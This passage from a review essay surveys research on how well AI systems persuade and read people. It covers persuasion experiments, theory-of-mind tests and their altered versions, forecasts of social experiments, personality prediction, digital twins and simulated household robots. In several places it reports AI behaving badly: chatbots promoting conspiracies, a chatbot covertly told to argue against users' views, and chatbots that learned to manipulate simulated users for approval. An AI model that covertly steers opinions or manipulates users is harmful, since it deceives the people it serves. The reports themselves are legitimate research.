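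Falsehood does not seem to have helped, because a model instructed to invent information was no more persuasive. Falsehood may matter more when the truth offers little support for the position being argued. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with people who were unsure about them. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, but they became much worse at raising it when they had to keep to accurate information. An experiment that measures only how far opinions move would count both changes as success, even though misleading someone is not a favourable influence.

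### Informing people and reading them

Suppose a man wants his elderly mother to stop driving. He could give her accident figures, or he could work out that she is afraid of losing her Thursday visits to a friend and offer to take her. Either might persuade her. He needs to know about the subject to use the figures, but he needs to understand his mother to make the offer, and only that understanding would also help him in a quarrel with her about a wedding.

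The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from the first kind of knowledge and from how fast it can write that knowledge down. If reading people were its main strength, information about them should have helped it more. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the tailored versions used people's initial opinions and their reasons for them, and some also used details such as age and party. Tailoring added less than half a point. The models may have already learned enough about people from the conversations, or they may have used the extra information badly. People may also respond to the same arguments in much the same way, so that even a perfect reader of people would gain little by tailoring the arguments.

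*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separated the two abilities with a game that the persuader could lose by revealing too much. The persuader revealed facts about three policy proposals to get a target to choose a particular one. Suppose the persuader wanted proposal A. The target might initially prefer C, switch to A after learning two particular facts, and choose B after learning everything. In one version of the game, the persuader could see what the target knew and wanted, and in the other, the persuader had to find out by asking.

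When the target was a program that responded only to relevant facts, OpenAI's model o3 did very well if it could see what the target knew and wanted, but no better than chance if it had to ask. Human persuaders did moderately well in both versions. When the targets were people, o3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders, most clearly when it had information about the targets. It could therefore persuade people without showing that it could find out what they knew and wanted. The model is from 2025, so newer ones may ask better questions.

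Knowledge and speed are still advantages, and a large model's knowledge comes partly from the breadth of its training data, which includes more about the monarchy, Ukraine and child benefits than any debater has read. These experiments therefore support the claim that a system trained on many people's writing can influence strangers' opinions more than expert individuals can, but they give little reason to think that it understands those strangers better.

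### Predicting which argument will work

*PERSO* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) tested models' understanding of the other side more directly. It used 200 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark replies that changed their mind. In one task, models and people saw a post and two replies and had to identify the one that had changed the poster's mind. In the others, they saw a post and one reply and had to choose what the poster would believe, feel or intend afterwards.

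| Task | Best model | Best person | Average of three people | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the successful reply | 76% | 75% | 60% | 50% |
| Predict belief | 83% | 85% | 70% | 25% |
| Predict emotion | 59% | 65% | 60% | 25% |
| Predict intention | 80.5% | 85% | 72.5% | 25% |

Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-397B did best at identifying the successful reply, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on the other three tasks. The best models roughly matched the best person at judging arguments and were slightly behind at predicting the poster's state of mind. Emotion was hardest for the models, and the best of them did no better than the average person.

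The human scores are only a rough guide because they come from three computer science students who judged 20 pairs of replies each. A person who is right 75% of the time would often score ten points higher or lower on 20 pairs, so the one-point gap between the best model and the best person could easily be chance. Always choosing the longer reply would have scored 65.5%, better than two of the three students.

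Zamani and colleagues also used only discussions in which the successful reply had more upvotes than the unsuccessful one, so a model could do well by judging what the forum liked instead of what the poster would find convincing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the answer key for the questions about states of mind after reading the poster's next message. When the students also saw that message, they agreed well with one another about beliefs but less well about emotions, so some of the answers about emotions may be debatable.

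### Eight weeks of covert argument

People in these experiments had agreed to discuss a topic that the researchers chose. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice input, and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for their own purposes. After four weeks, they instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Other users kept the ordinary chatbot throughout the eight weeks. At the end, some of this second group had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

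The open conversation moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 21 percentage points in the direction the chatbot argued. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, which could be chance. But a finer scale based on three questions showed a small effect of the covert argument, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

One reason is that the chatbot seldom had a chance to persuade. It mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, even though the researchers had chosen a topic related to work and money and later added features to encourage such conversations. Four in ten users never encountered the argument. But this does not explain the whole difference, because the estimated effect on people who did encounter it was only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to make the argument also encountered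 it more often, but they were not more persuaded.

The covert messages contained a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. This fits the finding that AI persuades by supplying a lot of information. The comparison also favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while many users had last heard the covert argument days or weeks earlier.

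Changing a friend's mind also requires raising the subject at a good moment without seeming to push. The chatbot did this imperfectly. Its users were slightly more likely than others to find it biased and to think it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. But its instructions limited it to one mention in a relevant conversation, so the experiment does not show how well it could have done if it had been freer to choose when to raise the subject.

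### Other topics, audiences and settings

In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI was more persuasive than people on all ten policy proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that leading models also outperformed standard campaign advertisements, although some models were much better than others. But opinions about candidates seem harder to move than opinions about policies. In American trials described in PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, a chatbot moved support for presidential candidates by nearly four points out of 100.

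The AI's lead over human persuaders was also statistically clear in 46 of the 49 groups tested, such as people of a particular age or political leaning. It was larger among people who initially disagreed with the proposal and among those who knew less about the issue. People who know less have more to learn from a long list of facts, so the larger lead among them is what one would expect if the AI persuades mainly by informing.

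Speech might reduce the AI's lead considerably. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, while people speak at around 150. An AI can put 294 words on a screen at once but would need about two minutes to say them, and a human opponent could say as much in that time. The debaters also could not paste in prepared answers or start typing before the other person had replied, both of which are possible in an ordinary chat. A canvasser on a doorstep can also see when someone is losing interest.

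When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, about five to ten months after most of the conversations, the changes in opinion had shrunk substantially for both AI and human persuaders. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

Tadepalli (2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*) argues that if AI were as persuasive in ordinary life as in experiments, political campaigns and intelligence agencies would already be using it with visible results. He finds no evidence of this. Such results could be hard to see, since few campaigns would announce that a chatbot had changed people's minds. But the experiment with covert argument is a good reason to expect AI to be less persuasive outside a study, where people can avoid the subject or stop reading.

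*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The chatbots that learned to exploit simulated users' approval were manipulating them. An AI that overwhelms someone with 37 claims in 15 minutes is harder to classify, because the person can in principle inspect each claim but has little time to.

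All of the human persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust. A mother who should stop driving is more likely to hear it from her son than from a debating champion, but the experiments didn't test AI against persuaders like him.

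## Altered stories and unpublished experiments: whether the skill carries over to new questions

A chatbot that helps a son persuade his mother to stop driving has learned from many accounts of families in the same position. It may apply general knowledge from those accounts to his mother, such as that people fear losing their independence. Or it may match his question to similar ones and give the answer that usually followed. Both methods give much the same answer to a common question. To tell which method a chatbot uses, researchers need questions that resemble familiar ones but have different answers, or questions that did not exist when developers collected the training data.

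### The false-belief task

Much of this dispute has been about theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person believes, wants or knows. The standard test is the false-belief task. In one version, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves for work. The question is where John will look for the cat when he comes home. The correct answer is the basket, because he did not see Mark move it. Young children often say the box, because they do not yet separate what they know from what John knows. In another version, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam cannot see inside and reads the label, so she should believe the bag contains chocolate.

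In 2023, Michal Kosinski of Stanford University gave such stories to several language models. GPT-3.5, the best of them, assigned a 98% probability to John looking in the basket and 99% to Sam expecting chocolate. Kosinski concluded that it did as well as nine-year-old children. For the version of the study he published in 2024, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks, so that models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in language models or the classic tests do not measure it, which *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) calls a controversial conclusion.

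### Small changes that broke the answers

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), the psychologist Tomer Ullman altered small details in Kosinski's stories so that the correct answers should have changed. GPT-3.5 mostly still gave the original answers.

| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it contains chocolate | 95% |
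| Sam cannot read | Sam believes it contains chocolate | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it contains popcorn | Sam believes it contains chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it contains chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them, and John looks around | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
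| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is where John left it | 99% |

Ullman told GPT-3.5 that Sam was delighted to find the transparent bag, then asked what she loves eating. The model correctly favoured popcorn. In an earlier version of the paper, it had favoured chocolate, apparently because the prompt contained a double space.

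Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average score. If a machine answers a hundred simple multiplications correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply. The comparison is a good one, but many people who know how to multiply would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads, so a failure can also come from one difficult step in an otherwise sound method.

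Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for such a step. They used fourteen stories like the one about the transparent bag and ran each version twenty times. In one, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam" and is delighted, and the model has to say which of the two she loves eating. GPT-4 was right 20% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so it was usually following the label.

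The researchers then added missing steps one at a time. Stating that anyone could see inside the container made no difference. Adding that Anna looked at the container after reading the label raised GPT-4's score to 40%, and adding that she also recognised what was inside raised it to 90%. When the sentence instead said she recognised what was on the label, the score was only 27%, so the extra words alone don't explain the improvement.

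GPT-4 could therefore usually infer what Anna wanted from what she knew, but it missed that someone who looks at a tub of ice cream recognises the ice cream. This is a more specific fault than having no theory of mind, though the added sentence also supplied much of the inference the model needed to make. GPT-3.5 got only 54% right even with that sentence.

### People and newly written stories

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2 with 1,907 people. Each model took each test in fifteen separate chats. The tests covered false beliefs, irony, hints, social blunders and "strange stories" about things such as misdirection. GPT-4 did better than people on irony, hints and strange stories, and both got nearly all the false-belief questions right.

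Because most of these tests were public, the researchers also wrote new items with the same logic but different content. GPT-4 did about as well on the new items as on the old ones, so memorised answers do not explain its scores. But a system that had learned only the pattern of a false-belief story would also pass a new one with a violin instead of a cat.

GPT-4 did worse than people on the test of social blunders. In one item, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would be hurt, but when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it usually answered that the story did not make this clear. When the researchers asked whether Lisa was more likely to have known or not, it was right every time, so its low score came from caution.

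LLaMA2 scored higher than people on this test, but the correct answer to the question about the speaker's knowledge is always no. Further experiments suggested that LLaMA2 tended to answer that the speaker didn't know, whatever the story. A model can therefore score well because of a bias that happens to suit the test, or badly despite having worked out the answer.

Strachan and colleagues also gave alterations like Ullman's to 757 people. GPT models did badly on them again, but people failed half of them too. This weakens Ullman's argument, which assumes that such changes do not matter to anyone with a theory of mind. Some of Ullman's stories are also confusing. The one with a question about Mark ends with the statement that neither he nor John knows what happened while they were away, although Mark moved the cat himself. The people who failed the alterations may have recognised a familiar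 puzzle and stopped reading closely, or they may have overlooked what transparency implies. The experiment could not show which.

### How newer models do

GPT-3.5's failures are a poor guide to current models. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. These included GPT-5 and a version of Claude that could also answer without reasoning. Ullman's published stories might have been in the newer models' training data, so the researchers wrote a new story for each of his principles.

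The reasoning models handled altered stories and prompts consistently better. De Haan and colleagues think these models find the correct solution more reliably, rather than reasoning about minds in a new way. The ice cream results fit this explanation. A model that first writes "the tub is transparent, so Anna can see what is in it" has supplied the step that GPT-4 missed. Writing down the screenwriter's name similarly helped a model combine facts from different sources.

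On one kind of false-belief story, GPT-5 avoids a mistake that adults make. Someone leaves an object in a blue container, and it ends up in a red one while they are away. Adults who know this overestimate the chance that the person will look in the red container, a bias psychologists call the curse of knowledge. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2026), GPT-5 gave almost exactly 100% to the blue container and 0% to the red one, whatever it had learned about the true location. That is the ideal answer to the puzzle, but it may be overconfident as a forecast, since people sometimes forget where they left things.

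Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, examined how models process such stories internally, working mainly with Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model from Alibaba. Certain components in its middle layers tracked whether a representation differed from the current state of the world. The same components did this for stories about outdated photographs, which involve no beliefs. For example, if someone photographs the cat in the basket and Mark then moves the cat, the photograph still shows it in the basket. The results don't rule out other components that deal only with beliefs.

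A general mechanism may be a strength, because one that works for beliefs, photographs and even tasks without ordinary language is more likely to carry over to a new story than a stock of memorised ones. But this mechanism suits false beliefs that come from missing an event. A father who can't bear to think that his son took the money may believe that he didn't, and comparing what the father saw with what happened would not reveal that belief.

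### Predicting someone and adapting to them

All of these tests require inferring what a character thinks or will do. Riemer, Weisz, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, call this literal theory of mind. They distinguish it from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt sensibly to another's behaviour during an interaction.

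Suppose a model plays rock, paper, scissors against someone who always plays rock. After a few rounds, it shows literal theory of mind if it predicts rock again, and functional theory of mind if it plays paper. A person who expects rock will normally play paper, but Riemer and colleagues argue that researchers cannot assume the same of language models, whose reasoning is not always consistent. They found that many openly available models were good at predicting their partners but struggled to adapt to them, even when the partners' behavior was extremely simple. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same weakness as a gap between knowing and doing.

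The models in *Social Arena* understood scenes better than they acted in them. Similarly, a chatbot might correctly tell a man that his father refuses help whenever anyone offers it directly, then draft a message offering help directly. A test made only of questions about the father would not reveal this problem.

The gap may be closing in some models. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether models can plan and act to bring about beliefs in others. Judging by its statistics, GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the false-belief tasks and people on 55%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was close to people at 48%, but Claude Opus 4.1 reached 36% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 34%. These models all came out in 2025 and would probably all do well on the story of John's cat, so success on that classic task reveals little about how well a model can act on what others believe.

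### Experiments the model could not have read about

The best evidence that models have general knowledge of people comes from forecasts of social experiments. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 American survey experiments with nationally representative samples. In such an experiment, some participants might read a message about a policy while others read nothing, and then all rate the policy. The original researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only favorable results.

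Hewitt and colleagues described a participant to GPT-4, showed it what that participant would have seen, and asked how they would respond. They repeated this for many simulated participants and calculated

predicted effect = average answer with the message − average answer without it.

Across 476 effects, GPT-4's predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real results. For studies that were still unpublished, and so could not have been in its training data, the correlation was 0.90. If the model had been recalling results it had read, its accuracy should have dropped for these studies.

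The final version in *Nature*, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It describes GPT-4's accuracy as similar to that of pooled human forecasts, whereas the working paper reported that GPT-4 equalled or surpassed human forecasters. Accuracy was also high for leading open-weight models, so the result does not depend on one company's system.

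Matching a pool of forecasters is harder than matching one of them, so GPT-4 was probably better at this task than most individual forecasters, though not necessarily the best. The economist Steve Bickley, who discussed the study for the Queensland University of Technology, notes that combining the model's forecasts with people's gave more accurate results than using either alone, as it did for estimates of social norms.

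An earlier test gave a similar result. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared how well models and 119 experts forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The experts' combined forecasts correlated with the results at 0.87, GPT-4's at 0.89 and GPT-3.5's at only 0.07. GPT-3.5 had also learned from the writing of a vast number of people, so breadth of data is not enough to produce this skill.

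### What the forecasts get wrong

Predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still be the wrong size. If three messages change opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1. Bickley reports that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Halving its predictions would correct them only if the exaggeration stays the same in new kinds of experiment. GPT-4 may exaggerate because a simulated participant takes in every word of a message, while many real participants skim.

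The model was also less accurate on megastudies, which test many ways of achieving the same goal in one large experiment. Across 606 effects from 15 megastudies, its correlations were still comparable to those of pooled experts. Part of the model's skill in the main collection may therefore come from recognising which kinds of experiment produce large effects. Choosing the best of twenty similar messages is harder, and closer to what someone needs when deciding how to word an apology.

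Models also have more trouble predicting interaction effects, in which an effect is stronger or weaker depending on the circumstances. For example, an apology might work well between friends and badly between a manager and an employee. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that, in large replication projects, GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of published main effects in psychology but only 46% to 63% of interactions. GPT-4 also produced clear effects where the original studies had found none. Interactions are harder to establish with human participants too, so some of the published ones may be wrong.

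Training a model on part of an experiment does not necessarily help it predict the rest. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) describes an attempt to train models this way on trials in Sweden and Ghana. The trained models could rank participants to some extent, but the effects they predicted followed the differences between groups in the pilot data. If the treated group in a small pilot did well by chance, the model would predict a similar advantage for the remaining participants. The training data of OLMo 2, one of the models used, included the Swedish paper but not the Ghanaian one. For Ghana, adding simulated participants produced no detectable gain. The real effects were uncertain, which makes the trials weaker evidence against the method.

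### Centaur and altered tasks

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, went further by training a model directly on people's behaviour in experiments. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 70 billion weights, to predict participants' choices, using more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur predicted choices better than the best models psychologists had built for each task, and Binz and colleagues report that it still predicted choices well when tasks had new cover stories or altered structures. A new cover story might turn a choice between slot machines into a choice between fishing spots with the same odds.

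This is mostly evidence about how people learn, remember and gamble, not about how they treat each other. It also doesn't show how Centaur makes its predictions. Someone who has chosen the left slot machine nine times in a row will probably choose it again, and a model can learn that pattern without understanding what a slot machine is. Centaur's good predictions under a new cover story may partly come from such patterns.

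Critics object to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that it leads towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and notes that Binz and colleagues toned down their claims before publication. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether reproducing people's behaviour means sharing the mechanisms behind it. Social skill concerns results, so the mechanism matters mainly because it affects what happens when circumstances change. Critics raise a more direct objection when they report that Centaur ignored changed instructions. A person told to pick the worst option instead of the best would do so, and a model that still predicts the usual choice has learned what people tend to do in that experiment, not how they respond to instructions.

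### New customs and institutions

Current models usually handle new wording and new items, and GPT-4 also handled new studies. But even the unpublished experiments had Americans read familiar kinds of text, and Americans' opinions fill much of the training data. Societies with different customs and institutions that nobody has lived under before are bigger changes, and the evidence on them is thinner and less favourable.

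Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, had a model predict the outcomes of 319 published experiments on behaviour in everyday settings. It was right 78% of the time but did worse on experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports that it was also less accurate outside Western countries. In Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico* (2025), researchers warn that simulated participants do not generalise well to new settings. Most of the models that Eriksson and colleagues tested were poor at estimating how norms had changed.

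Suppose a company lets employees set one another's pay. Few people have written about working under such a rule, but many have written about envy, favours and unfair bosses. A model with general knowledge of people should be able to predict who will complain and which friendships will suffer, while one that relies on similar cases might describe an ordinary pay dispute, in which employees are angry at a manager who no longer sets their pay.

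*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* recommends recording models' predictions before a trial begins and using models whose training data are known. Researchers could do the same at a company about to adopt the pay rule, asking models and experienced managers what will happen and then interviewing the employees a year later. Neither group could have read the answer, because it would not exist yet, and the managers' forecasts would show how hard the question is for people.

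## Reading one particular person, on paper and in live encounters

Critics of the strong claim argue that broad experience teaches a system about people in general, but comforting or advising someone requires understanding one person at a particular moment. A manager with a forecast of how employees will take a new pay rule may still not know why one of them has stopped coming to lunch. The manager may know that this employee is usually shy and still have no idea what she is thinking today. So far, machines have been better at judging what someone is usually like than at following what they know or feel at a given moment.

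### Judging personality from Facebook likes

Before giving language models the false-belief stories, Kosinski had worked on a much simpler kind of model. Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, used data from 86,220 volunteers who had answered 100 questions about their own personality. The answers gave each volunteer a score on the "Big Five" traits, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts a trait from the Facebook pages a person has liked:

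predicted trait = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + …

Here x₁ is 1 if the person liked the first page and 0 if not, and so on for every other page. The weights b come from other people's likes and answers, and reflect what each like tends to indicate. The formula applies these weights to one person's own likes, so general knowledge about people makes knowledge of that individual possible.

The formula's predictions correlated at 0.56 with people's descriptions of themselves, while questionnaires filled in by their Facebook friends correlated at 0.49. The difference is small. If scores follow a bell curve, the formula would pick the more extraverted of two random volunteers about 69% of the time, and a friend would about 66% of the time.

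The formula's accuracy rose with the number of likes. According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, it needed 10 likes to beat a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend or flatmate, 150 to beat a parent or sibling, and 300 to beat a spouse. The average user had about 227, enough to beat all of these except the spouse. These figures compare the formula with the average person in each group, so some spouses surely did better than the formula.

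Friends were also at a disadvantage. Quartz's *facebook data know you better than your own mother* points out that their questionnaire had only 10 questions, or two per trait. Short questionnaires give noisy scores, and noise lowers a correlation:

observed correlation = correlation without noise × √reliability,

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not noise. If the friends' questionnaire had a reliability below about 0.77, removing the noise would have put them level with the formula or ahead of it. Two-question scales often fall below that, so a longer form might have removed the formula's lead.

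Critics can also dispute the study's use of self-descriptions as the standard. A man who calls himself easy-going counts as easy-going, even if everyone who has lived with him disagrees. The researchers had fitted the formula to reproduce these self-descriptions, while friends reported what they saw. In the study of American norms, the models' task similarly differed from people's.

Youyou and colleagues partly answered this by testing the judgments against other facts about people's lives. The computer's judgments predicted outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health better than friends' judgments did, and for some outcomes better than people's own descriptions. But likes can reveal some of these things directly. For example, liking a politician's page largely reveals a person's political attitude, so predicting it takes no insight into character.

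The researchers conceded that people have an advantage in judging others because human perception is flexible and "able to capture many subconscious cues unavailable to machines", as quoted in Varsity's *What we’re Like*. These cues matter most for the part of the manager's problem that a personality score leaves out.

### How well people read each other's thoughts

In an interview with Bye (2011), the psychologist William Ickes described his method for measuring how well people follow what someone else is thinking. Two people talk while a camera records them. Each then watches the recording alone, stops it wherever they remember having had a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. Each watches again, and the researchers pause the recording at the moments the partner marked so the viewer can write down a guess at what the partner was thinking or feeling. Raters compare the guesses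 with the partner's notes and give a score from 0 (no idea) to 100 (perfect).

People are bad at reading a particular person. Guessing from a rough sense of the topic and stereotypes about the partner gives a score of about 5. Strangers who have just talked average about 20, close friends about 30, and married couples the same as friends or slightly higher. Scores seem to have an upper limit of around 60.

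If we take these figures at face value, general knowledge contributes 5 points, the conversation another 15, and the friendship 10 more. That supports the critics, since most of what people read in others comes from the encounter. But the 5 points reflect what ordinary people know about others, and a model trained on millions of people's writing might do better with general knowledge alone.

The extra 10 points probably come from what friends know about each other. *Stereotypes and Empathic Accuracy* describes a 1992 study by Stinson and Ickes in which male friends were more accurate than strangers, and neither similar personalities nor a more involved conversation explained the difference. It also describes research on personality judgments in which the less well people knew someone, the more they relied on a generalised idea of a person.

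Relying on a generalisation can do harm if it is wrong. Ickes and his colleagues showed married men recordings of women telling a therapist about problems in their marriages. Men who abused their wives tended to believe that women constantly have critical, rejecting thoughts about men, and they were worse at working out what the women were thinking. A model with a mistaken picture of people in general could likewise misread everyone it talks to.

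The human standard is therefore low in absolute terms. A system that scored 35 would read people better than the average close friend does but still miss most of what they were thinking.

### Imitating a named individual

More recently, researchers have studied whether a language model can answer questions as a particular person would. They call such a model a digital twin. They usually give it a lot of information about the person and then compare its answers to new questions with the person's own.

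The results look contradictory. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes twins built from 2,058 Americans' answers to 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic choices. The twins were about 72% accurate, which was 88% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own earlier answers. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) also tested twins that were each given one person's answers to over 500 questions. Across 19 studies and 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share misinformation, the twins' answers correlated with those people's answers at only 0.20 on average. By the same calculation as for the likes, a twin would correctly order two random people about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

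Both results can be right because accuracy and correlation measure different things. Suppose 80% of people say they would return a lost wallet. A twin that predicts this answer for everyone is right 80% of the time but never identifies anyone who would keep it. Correlation measures how well the twins tell people apart, so knowing what most people say doesn't raise it. In the 2025 studies, the twins were only modestly more accurate than the same model without the personal information. They also stereotyped people and made them too rational and too alike.

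Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, ran a test closer to that of Youyou and colleagues. They gave GPT-4 and three open models a person's Facebook posts and had them fill in a 60-question personality test as that person. The answers were not consistently better than those the models gave without the posts, and supplying more posts did not consistently help either. The models did best with people who scored near the middle on each trait, where a guess at the average is nearly right, and often placed unusual people too close to the middle.

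These models are old, and newer ones may do better. The simple formula from 2015 also used Facebook data, but it was built from tens of thousands of examples that linked likes to personality scores. The chatbots had only one person's posts and whatever they had learned about personality from general text. Data from many people seem to help most with reading an individual when they pair each person's traces with the facts that a system must predict.

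Later training may make the problem worse. *Synthetic Personalities* cites a 2026 benchmark called Psych-201, on which post-training systematically reduced how closely models matched human behaviour. Asking an ordinary chatbot to adopt someone's persona did not improve its predictions for that individual. A chatbot trained to be reasonable and agreeable may be poorly suited to imitating someone unreasonable and disagreeable.

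### From three-second clips to household robots

Everyday encounters require people to read behaviour as it happens. In 2025, Kathy Garcia, Leyla Isik and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University asked people to watch three-second video clips and rate what was going on, including whether those shown were interacting or communicating. They then tested whether more than 350 image, video and language models could predict the ratings. All of the models fell short of people. Models given written captions did better than models that processed the footage, but people had written the captions and had therefore already identified what was happening in the clips.

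Newer models can interpret images and act on them. In *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), such models control a household robot in simulated homes, including those of an older couple, an engaged couple and two flatmates. A resident tying their shoes by the door might remark that it is raining. The robot should fetch a rain jacket if the resident said on an earlier morning that they cycle to work, and perhaps do nothing if they drive. The model receives panoramic still images, the residents' words and a record of the week so far. It issues commands such as walking to a room, picking something up or speaking, and another language model produces the residents' reactions.

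GPT-6 Astra passed 83.5% of the 750 scored episodes and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 82.0%, compared with 24.3% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o did poorly partly because it often wrote a reply without giving the command to say it aloud.

Kim and colleagues also compared skills across six companies' best models in the three households. The models passed about 88% of episodes on "repair", meaning adjusting or stopping an action when someone changes or withdraws a request, and 87.4% on applying what they remembered about a resident. On theory of mind they passed 66.1%. In one such episode, a flatmate has had a rotten apple thrown away while the other was out, and the other then asks the robot to fetch it. The robot should explain that the apple is gone. The situation is like the false-belief stories, except that the robot has to notice the mistaken belief during a chore, without being asked what anyone believes.

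The six models varied widely around this average, from 26.7% for the weakest to 86.7% for the strongest. Theory of mind was one of five skills that were particularly hard for the models. Claude Fable 5.2 did only 6.6 points worse on these five than on the other ten, while Alibaba's small Qwen3.8-27B did 34.1 points worse. This weakness may therefore be nearly gone in the strongest models, at least in simulated homes. Episodes with several people who had competing wishes were still the hardest for almost every leading model.

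The main results include no human scores, so they don't show how far the models are from a considerate person. Some of the expected answers are also debatable. In one example, a resident has told only the robot that they are ill, and a flatmate asks the robot whether the resident is angry. The expected reply reveals the illness. Many people would say "no, I don't think so" and leave the resident to mention the illness.

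The simulated residents are also easier to read than real people. Their expressions and posture are always clearly positive or negative, and the robot sees still images instead of continuous movement. Success in these homes therefore doesn't show that newer models have caught up with people on brief clips of real behaviour.

One result suggests that general knowledge does not get in the way of dealing with a particular household. In 11 episodes, the researchers reversed a family's stated customs, for example by having children served before elders at the Korean New Year. Models that passed under the original custom also passed under the reversed one in 56 of 57 cases. They could set aside what is usual when the family's own rule was stated. But people seldom state their rules so clearly, and a guest usually has to work them out.

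### Sounding kind and finding out what is wrong

Readers' preference for chatbots' written sympathy doesn't show whether the chatbots understood the person's trouble. *MentalHospital* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined this with simulated patients built from 1,193 real psychiatric records. Twelve models, eight specialists and fourteen trainees interviewed the patients, ordered examinations, wrote notes, made a diagnosis and planned treatment. The table gives some of the results. Every column except empathy checks each model's or person's work against the patient's record.

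| | Expressed empathy (1–5) | Facts found in the interview | Examinations ordered | Diagnosis (ranking score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 1.22 | 82% | 92% | 83% |
| Trainees | 1.63 | 78% | 71% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.50 | 69% | 23% | 50% |
| Baichuan-M2 (medical model) | 1.29 | 51% | 25% | 43% |
| MedGemma-4B (small medical model) | 2.16 | 26% | 9% | 3% |

The model with the highest empathy score was the worst at diagnosis, and the specialists had the lowest empathy score. Averaged over the five objective measures, Baichuan-M2 trailed the specialists by 37 points and GPT-5.5 by 36. Much of this gap comes from the measure for ordering examinations. Its answer key was what the hospitals had ordered, which gave an advantage to clinicians who know hospital routine. Without that measure, GPT-5.5 still trailed the specialists by 28 points.

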